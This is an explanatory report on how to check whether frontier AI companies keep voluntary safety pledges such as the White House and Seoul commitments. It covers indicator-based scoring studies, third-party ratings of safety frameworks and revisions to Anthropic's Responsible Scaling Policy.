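# Verifying Voluntary AI Safety Commitments and Using Third-Party Safety Ratings

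## What AI companies have promised, and what counts as checking

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public safety promise that no law requires a company to make. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models, have made a number of pledges, mostly in groups and mostly at a government's invitation. These include pledges to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to guard them against theft. Verifying a pledge means establishing whether the company has kept it, using evidence the company does not fully control.

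The two most important sets of pledges outside China are the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Chinese companies have signed their own commitments.

### The White House commitments

The Biden administration gathered signatures in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises:

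1. Red-team models, meaning attack them on purpose to find out how they fail or how people could misuse them, with outside experts taking part.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
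5. Give users a way to tell when audio or images come from an AI system.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and appropriate uses of new models.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

The promises cover less than the list suggests. Those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than the company's current best, so a smaller or cheaper release can fall outside them. In the July 2023 version, they applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company some way behind the leaders would have had to do very little under that wording.

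The signatories intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as "an important bridge to government action". President Trump later rescinded the executive order on AI that followed, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

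### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Nine of the first sixteen signatories had already signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Inflection. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

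The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in the policy archive AGORA, repeats the White House list in a single paragraph as current best practice. It adds a commitment by each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how the company will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models.

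The framework has to cover how the company assesses risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and gives examples. It also describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches one. That procedure includes a pause pledge, in which signatories commit, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds. The remaining commitments cover internal responsibilities and openness to outsiders.

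Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may later change its approach if it publishes the reasons. Two signatories could therefore both keep the pledge while tolerating quite different amounts of risk. The transparency clause has an exception for commercially sensitive information, and in practice the company decides when it applies. However, a note to the text states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which goes further than the White House document.

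Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments came with a body to monitor them. Wang and colleagues identify the main design flaw of the White House commitments as the lack of any mechanism for following up on the promises or telling the public what companies had done. Under the Seoul commitments, signatories should explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks. Volunteers later carried out the only checks so far, and they found large gaps.

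More recent pledges have mostly followed this pattern. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). It calls for internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that it had no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, also agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

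These texts are public, but the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models is not, so outsiders cannot check companies against it. The framework supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. Three months after the order, a group of policy advocates was still asking the president to release the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

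### Why companies pledge, and what an unkept pledge costs

Companies give respectable reasons for signing, some of them probably sincere. Voluntary measures let a company try different methods and can allow it to use one set of practices in several countries. When the Seoul commitments came out, OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed their emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops, and Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes both. Companies also have more ordinary incentives. Writing about environmental programmes, Jennifer Nash of Harvard Business School and a co-author list rewards from public recognition to limited relief from regulation.

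Companies may also make pledges to keep stricter rules away. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes and measured their support for regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced that support in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

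A later replication weakens part of this. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) found no effect in its full sample, and a drop of less than two points out of 100 among participants who passed a check on whether the experimental manipulation had worked. However, its conclusion concerns the lay public and leaves open whether officials and activists respond as they did in the original experiments. Officials matter more here. The frontier AI industry is also small enough for a single meeting to bring in most of it, the condition under which the original effect appeared.

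Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. If a company signs a pledge and then changes nothing, the pledge can be worse than no pledge at all, as long as nobody notices. Wang and colleagues point out that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action. Without a pledge, a customer or legislator knows that no assurance exists and can act accordingly, but if they believe an unkept pledge, they may drop a question they would otherwise have pressed or put off a law.

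### What would prove a promise kept

How hard it is to notice depends on what the company promised: to publish something, to follow a process, or to reach an outcome.

Promises to publish are the easiest to check. Under the sixth White House commitment, companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Anyone can look for the report, and its absence is evidence that the company broke its promise. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework can be checked in the same way. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed twelve companies with a published framework, while twenty had signed the promise. People who disagree about whether a release was "significant" or whether a thin document counts can at least consult the same text.

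A promise to follow a process concerns what happens inside the company. The third White House commitment, for example, includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Verifying this would require the list of people with access, the system logs, and probably a conversation with whoever administers the systems. A published access policy would show only that the company has written one. A company that publishes nothing may still be following the rule, since, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the sixth commitment is the only one of the eight in which companies promised to make such information public.

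For a promised outcome, the evidence lies in how the system behaves. The fifth White House commitment calls for mechanisms "that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". A tester can generate a few hundred images, crop and compress them, and see whether the watermark survives and whether the company's detection tool still recognises them. The company's paperwork is neither necessary for this nor enough. (A stubborn signatory might reply that it promised a mechanism and not a mechanism that works, though the commitment does use the word "robust".)

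Real clauses often combine several kinds of promise. The pause pledge involves published thresholds, an internal process for measuring models against them, and an outcome, which is that risk stays below those thresholds. It is also unusually hard to check because it takes effect only when a model reaches a threshold. If a company never reports reaching one, its models may be safe, its tests may be too weak to detect the danger, or its threshold may be too high to matter. In each case, an outsider sees an ordinary product launch. Some clauses are also too vague for any evidence to count against them. The seventh White House commitment has companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which nobody can verify until somebody decides what empowering a team consists of.

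### Where the evidence comes from

A company's own word is the least independent evidence that it has kept a commitment. It has some use, because outsiders can test a specific statement, but companies tend to interpret their promises loosely. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, as meeting the commitment on outside discovery of vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no credit for this because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

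Published documents are stronger evidence than a spokesperson's assurance. They include safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports that developers release with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. The company still decides what goes into them, but a dated text is harder to reinterpret than a spoken assurance, and readers can compare it with later versions. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

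When outsiders run the tests, the company no longer controls the results, but it often still controls access. Anyone can test a product on sale or download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation, which four major developers agreed to provide at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Brundage and colleagues note that even developers that grant access can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what the testers publish. So a tester with an ordinary customer account may be more independent than one with a contract, but may also have less access.

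The most thorough check is an audit, which here means an inspection with access to records, systems and staff that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels according to how much the auditor still has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or insure against their failures, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. They are still right that auditors need internal access, because testing a chatbot cannot show who can copy its weights.

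### A verdict, an audit and a rating

Checking a pledge means judging whether a specific clause was kept, was broken, or can't be assessed from the available evidence. Promises about process often fall into the last group. Auditors can supply the missing evidence, and they can also judge a company against laws or industry standards that no pledge mentions. Their conclusions apply to the systems they examined, as those systems were at the time, and the public may see only a summary.

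A rating is a grade that an outside body gives a company by combining many indicators, each a specific question scored for every company. Ratings make companies comparable, usually from public information alone, but the total doesn't show the individual answers. Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI highest, at 83%, and Anthropic second, at 80%. Yet they found public evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, which the third White House commitment explicitly requires, at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. A buyer worried about stolen model weights who looked only at the totals would have missed this difference and picked OpenAI.

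The word "audit" in a pledge also needs careful reading. In December 2026, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). A signed contract would prove that they kept this promise, but they have not agreed to a date by which the auditor must finish the work.

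## Turning a pledge into questions that can be answered

A promise to "protect children" is too vague to mark as kept or broken, because two careful people could look at the same evidence and disagree about what the company had promised. The usual remedy is to break the pledge into indicators, each narrow enough to be marked yes or no. The fullest attempt so far is by Wang and colleagues, who did this for the White House commitments. Their procedure went wrong in places, but the same technique also works on safety frameworks and on the Chinese companies' commitments.

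### From eight commitments to 30 indicators

The rubric divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven per commitment. Each indicator takes its wording from the commitment, which makes it harder for a company to object that it never made that promise. Each also has a criterion stating what evidence counts as a yes. Sixteen companies had signed, so there were 480 questions to answer.

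The criteria do much of the work, as the seventh commitment shows. Its main sentence commits companies "generally" to five things, the last of which is working to manage the risks of AI. That item rules out almost nothing, and it got no indicator of its own. The other four became these questions:

- Does the company empower its trust and safety team, meaning the staff who deal with misuse of its products? It must name such a team and show that the team has the resources and authority to act on risks.
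- Does it advance AI safety research? It must produce research, or build tools for safeguards and safety tests.
- Does it advance privacy? Its efforts must concern what its models generate or how it stores users' data.
- Does it protect children? It must work with organisations such as Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, against sexual abuse material. Paying for outside research is not enough.

Only Google and Inflection met the requirement to have a trust and safety team. Google's team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's can block malicious users. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee and Microsoft had a responsible AI council, but neither counted because the requirement was applied literally. The promise is presumably meant to ensure that somebody inside the company can stop a harmful product, and a senior committee may be better placed to do so than a trust and safety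 team.

The other three criteria also led to close calls. Apple received credit for safety research for a paper about reducing toxic output, while Adobe's research on bias and fairness did not count. Meta received credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They were uneasy about the result and questioned whether commitments this broad mean anything.

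### Collecting the evidence and settling disputes

Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence only what companies had deliberately published about themselves by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They began with model cards, technical reports, policies and blog posts. Then, for each company and indicator, they asked the AI search service Perplexity what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and read the pages it returned.

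Questions about a particular model applied to the company's flagship, and this choice could lower a company's score. Microsoft's flagship was Phi-4, which it built itself. The Phi-4 technical report includes safety results but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so Microsoft got a "no" for reporting safety evaluations.

Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately, recording a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the other 117 and refined the criteria as it went. Some of the new rules clearly came from particular cases. One says that Senate testimony does not count as sharing information with government, because the company did not initiate the exchange and it is not ongoing. The team rejected claims by Cohere and Stability AI under this rule. Criteria nearly always need this kind of revision once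 scoring starts, but a rule written to settle one company's case must then be applied to the other fifteen.

The scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, which is only about halfway between the 50% expected from coin tosses and perfect agreement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, reached 89.4% agreement on 1,300 yes-or-no answers. Much of the difference probably comes from how the pledges are worded. The Index's researchers write their own questions, but Wang and colleagues had to work with the White House's wording, which they name as a core source of disagreement.

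The index's team also sent each company its provisional scores and allowed a week for a first response, a step that Wang and colleagues do not describe. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 of the 100 indicators. Not every update changes a score, but a checker who skips this step will probably record "no" for some questions where the company's reply would have justified a "yes".

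### What the scores showed

OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 marks, or 83%. Anthropic earned 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 4 marks, or 13%. The mean was about 53%. (The longer version of the paper gives Microsoft 83% at one point, but the individual marks in its appendix add up to 73%, as in the Wang and colleagues conference version.)

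Each of the top four companies scored one mark more than the next, and the scorers initially disagreed on about seven answers per company, so the order at the top means very little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to be explained by those disagreements.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. They averaged 74%, against about 40% for everyone else. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged about 44%. These two results largely overlap, because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself. A small part of the Forum's lead comes from the rubric, because membership alone earned two marks for sharing information.

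Security of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two marks each out of three. Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses had the second-lowest average, 34%. No company earned the mark for helping citizens understand the technology. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no mark for it because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

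### Counting the same answers two ways

An overall score depends on how much each promise counts. Wang and colleagues counted every indicator equally in their headline figures. Public reporting has seven indicators and securing model weights against theft has three, so public reporting counted more than twice as much. That ratio follows from how many items the drafters happened to list under each heading, not from a decision by anyone at the White House.

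The obvious alternative is to work out a percentage for each commitment and then average the eight percentages. Google and Microsoft show what changes:

| Commitment | Indicators | Google: yes | Microsoft: yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 4 | 4 |
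| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score, indicators equal** | 30 | **77%** | **73%** |
| **Score, commitments equal** | | **72%** | **74%** |

Google and Microsoft swap places when the weighting changes, even though the answers stay the same. When indicators count equally, each mark is worth 3.3 points. When commitments count equally, a mark for public reporting is worth 1.8 points and a mark for rewarding outsiders is worth 6.3. The second weighting therefore favors Microsoft, which has an extra mark for rewards, over Google, which has an extra mark for public reporting.

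The fourth commitment lets companies either set up new bounties, contests or prizes, or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues turned these options into two indicators and scored companies on both. Google met the commitment by extending its existing programme to cover generative AI, but got only half marks, as did Adobe, Amazon and Meta. Inflection had no existing programme, so it started a new one, and lost a mark for not having expanded an existing one.

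If either option counts as keeping the promise, the average for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%. Google's score with commitments weighted equally becomes 78%, which puts it ahead of Microsoft again. The indicators took their words from the pledge but lost the "or" that joined them. A checker who splits a sentence into indicators has to track whether its parts are joined by "and" or "or", and whether it promises something or only describes it. Another indicator, on whether an information-sharing forum passes on information about risks, comes from a sentence that only says what such a forum "can" do.

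Neither weighting is the correct one. Since Wang and colleagues published every answer with its justification, anyone can recalculate the scores with different weights.

### What a no can mean

Under the scoring rules, a "no" means the search found no published evidence good enough for a "yes". How close that comes to a broken promise depends on what the company promised.

When a company has pledged to publish something, its failure to publish comes close to showing that it broke the pledge. Under the sixth commitment, public reports should include the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming). Amazon, Google and Meta all described such testing of their flagship models but did not give the results. Whether each model was powerful enough for the commitment to apply is debatable, but the missing results are evidence against the companies.

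For weight security, by contrast, none of the noes was based on evidence that a company had left its weights unprotected. IBM and Nvidia sell customers security services that include insider-threat detection, but they got a no on that indicator because they had not clearly said that they use such measures on their own models. Cohere said that only employees who need access for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but it got a no because access to infrastructure is not the same as access to weights. Meta had announced that it intended to detect insider threats, but offered no evidence that it had started. Any of these companies might have had excellent or very poor security.

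Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons for silence. Details of security measures can help an attacker, and a company may not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government. But they argue that it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and prominent and companies have spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that companies could disclose more without harming themselves. At least one company satisfied each of the indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be compatible with staying secure.

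The second reply is better. It justifies criticising a company for saying nothing, and it puts some pressure on the others to match what a competitor has already published. But it doesn't make silence proof of a breach. A checker would do better to use separate labels for "no evidence found" and "evidence that the promise was broken", even though this makes totals harder to compute.

Some questions should also allow the answer "not applicable". The fifth commitment concerns audio and images, which many signatories' flagship models did not generate. Wang and colleagues gave these signatories an automatic yes on all four watermarking indicators, which added 13 percentage points to the scores of eight companies, among them Anthropic, IBM and Nvidia. A signatory that made no images and published nothing would have tied overall with Apple, which does make images and got none of the four marks.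 The automatic marks also explain why watermarking has the highest average of any commitment, at 92%. Among companies with audio or image models, the average was still about 84%.

Leaving such questions out of the total would be fairer. Anthropic would then have 20 marks out of 26, or 77%, level with Google. Scale AI would fall from 37% to 27%.

The promise on weight security also fitted some signatories badly. Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models, and the paper treats it inconsistently. The headline average of 17% counts Palantir as a zero, but the detailed tables give it three automatic yeses, which raises the average to 23% and cuts the number of companies scoring zero from eleven to ten. Meta and Stability AI give away the weights of the models on which they were judged. The promise covers unreleased weights, so it would have applied to those models only until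 release.

### What a yes can mean

Every "yes" is based on the company's own published account. OpenAI got a yes for restricting access to its weights because it had described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources. Nobody outside OpenAI checked that the service works as described or who has access. Wang and colleagues argue that relying on companies' own publications is fairer, since each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. But this reliance is a weakness for verification, so their study is best understood as a check on whether companies have accounted for their promises, which is a necessary first step.

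A company can also get a yes without doing everything it promised. Companies committed to detailed red-teaming with independent experts for all major releases within scope. Cohere got a yes for external red-teaming because it had taken part in a public challenge in 2023, before it released the 2024 model on which it was scored. IBM had hired an outside firm to red-team its Granite model but got a no because it had not explained how the exercise worked.

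A yes also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. The search for evidence went back to the beginning of 2023, but the first companies didn't sign until that July. Salesforce got a yes on protecting children based on a source from 2019, and Meta got a yes on climate research and on education based on sources from 2022. A company can keep a promise to continue what it already does without giving the White House anything new. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories may have scored better because their existing business practices were closer to the commitments. To find out what the pledge achieved, someone would have to answer the same 30 questions for June 2023, or for comparable companies that never signed.

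The scores are also getting old, since they describe companies as they were at the end of 2024, several generations of models ago. Wang and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025 but kept the same cut-off date for evidence, and no later rescoring of the White House commitments seems to have appeared. The search scripts and sources from Wang and colleagues' study are public, so repeating it would take far less work than the original did. Earlier checks were less systematic. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information and public reporting.

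### Writing a pledge that someone can check

Most of these difficulties began with the drafting. Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate future pledges.

They want commitments to state precisely both the goal and the evidence that would show the company had reached it. The details can go in an appendix if the main text has to stay readable. For the clause on trust and safety teams, a company might promise to publish, by a fixed date each year, the size of the team, the executive it reports to and the number of launches it delayed or stopped. The company could still game those figures, but it could not plausibly claim to have kept the promise if it published nothing by that date.

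They also want commitments to fit the company. A developer that trains its own models and a firm that builds products on top of them should not make the same commitment about securing model weights. The White House did better in 2024, when it obtained pledges against image-based sexual abuse that gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations based on the platforms they run.

The remaining recommendation is to build public reporting into the pledge. Six months after signing, companies could publish a report on what they had done under each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Of the three recommendations, this one would probably have changed the scores most, because companies so often scored "no" where they had disclosed nothing. Such a report would still be the company's own account. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done under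 each. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other developers, but make clear that the page does not prove Anthropic has met its commitments.

People interviewed for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, valued voluntary commitments as a first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. Precise wording could reduce that speed, because a company's lawyers will take longer over a clause with a date and a number, and some companies may refuse to sign. Wang and colleagues reply that a pledge can set a clear goal and still leave companies free to choose how to meet it. That seems right for most of the White House list. A government that accepts vaguer wording to get more signatures should expect to learn less about whether the signatories acted on their pledges.

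## Reading a safety framework and tracking its revisions

Working out what a company's safety framework obliges it to do takes much longer than the quick check of whether the company published one by the Seoul deadline of February 2025. These obligations can change whenever the company issues a new version.

### Was there a framework by the deadline?

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded the sixteen original signatories shortly after the 10 February deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

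Some of the ten companies that fell short had published nothing, while others had published a document that left something out. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from early 2025 lists frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies, so at least four of those that fell short had published one. These include Meta and xAI, though xAI's was still a draft.

The twelve companies with a framework were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Of the other eight signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining six had published nothing that METR could find: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's December 2025 update lists the same twelve companies.

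Even this simple count is open to dispute. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, listed Zhipu (now Z.ai) as having published a framework and begun to implement it, in a table based partly on companies' survey answers. Anyone repeating the check should ask for the document itself and keep a copy.

### How SaferAI scored the texts

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, read all twelve frameworks and scored what each one commits its company to do. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Their benchmark comes from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four dimensions:

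- Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model has reached the limit.
- Risk treatment: how the company protects its models against theft and misuse, and how it would keep control of them.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits them.

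Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Together they contain 65 weighted criteria, so the twelve frameworks produced 780 scores. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion, for example, is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks. The possible scores are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject and 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

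One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency. The team published its reasoning for every score, with the quotations it relied on.

| Dimension | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best clause from any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
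| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **Anthropic, 34%** | **51%** |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, followed by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%.

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that a young industry will score badly against practices that other industries developed over decades. The criteria also follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the co-authors, so companies lose marks for departing from SaferAI's own idea of good risk management. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place may partly reflect advice from the people who designed the benchmark.

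The individual scores are more useful than the totals. On protecting models from theft, Amazon got the highest score, 74%, for nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards. xAI got 0% because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". An auditor could check Amazon's text line by line in a data centre, but xAI's statement names no specific measure to check.

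All twelve companies share some gaps. Each scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Eight scored 0% for committing to look for kinds of risk nobody has yet listed, and the other four scored 10%. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the highest acceptable success rate for attempts to bypass them.

This method covers only the text of a framework, which a company can ignore. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. A company also gets credit under this method for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

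### What the 51% ceiling means

No company scored 51%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that figure for an imaginary company that copied the best-scoring clause on every criterion. An invented example with three companies and three criteria shows how the calculation works:

| Criterion | Weight | Company A | Company B | Company C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines danger thresholds | 40% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
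| Commits to pausing | 40% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Commits to an outside audit | 20% | 25% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| **Weighted total** | | **25%** | **35%** | **22%** | **55%** |

Company B has the highest total. A fourth company that copied A's thresholds, C's pause clause and B's audit clause would score 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 75 = 55%.

In the real data, governance has the highest ceiling because different companies do different things well. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI has a group that advises its leaders on safety, and Anthropic protects staff who report breaches of its policy, but no company scores well on all three.

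Stelling and colleagues conclude that much stronger frameworks are feasible now. Their conclusion is fairly persuasive because every clause in the imaginary framework already appears in a real one. But 24 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company that is unlikely to build a dangerous model gives up little by promising to stop work on one.

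The ceiling for risk analysis also looks like a mistake. It equals OpenAI's score of 28%, which should happen only if no company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension, but several did. G42, for instance, scored 90% for matching its security goals to the capability of its models, while OpenAI scored 10%. By the paper's method, both this ceiling and the overall 51% should be higher. (However, taking the highest of twelve scores biases the ceiling upward, because it favors scores that were too generous.) The paper suggests that companies do badly on risk analysis because good methods may not exist yet. That suggestion rests partly on the low ceiling, so it needs better support.

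### Clauses that nobody can break

A simple test for any clause is to describe an event that would break it, then ask whether an outsider could find out that the event had happened. The framework from Naver, a South Korean internet company, passes this test. Naver committed to evaluating its models every three months, or whenever their performance increases sixfold, so it would break its commitment if a model went four months without an evaluation.

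Companies sometimes miss targets this precise. Anthropic once had a three-month interval of its own, and in October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. The admission is in the policy archive on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

xAI's framework says that if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". xAI would comply with this whether it shut the system down or left it running, because "may" only permits what the company could already do. Changing "may" to "will" would only partly fix this, because xAI would still decide which risks are unjustifiable.

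G42 promises to seek outside experts' advice on its safeguards "as deemed appropriate". If it consults nobody, it can say it did not think advice was appropriate. G42 could keep this discretion and still make the clause checkable by promising to publish each decision not to consult, with the name of the person who made it.

A threshold that depends on competitors' models is also harder to verify. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta lists. If Meta builds a model that can help a small group make a biological weapon, but a rival's product can already do the same, the threshold doesn't apply, even though Meta's model is just as dangerous as it would be without the rival. To tell whether Meta kept its promise, an outsider would have to test the rival's model as well. If two companies have the same clause, each can cite the other's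 model as a reason its own threshold doesn't apply, and the whole industry can become less careful without anyone breaking a promise.

Such comparisons can be justified, because withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, and a fixed threshold can penalise the company that respects it. Stelling and colleagues also accept that some discretion makes sense while nobody knows which protections work, and note that outside auditors could hold a company to account even if its public promises are loose. But a company can report how dangerous its model is in absolute terms and make the comparison separately. Anthropic has promised to do this in its reports since February 2026, when it withdrew its pause pledge in the same document.

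### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts this history. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still included this commitment. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the commitment.

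| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training of more capable models | Delay only under stated conditions about competitors |
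| If a competitor is less careful | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No promise to delay |
| Standard of protection | Mostly set lists of controls for each safety level | A strong argument that the risk is contained |

In version 3.0, Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It promises to delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

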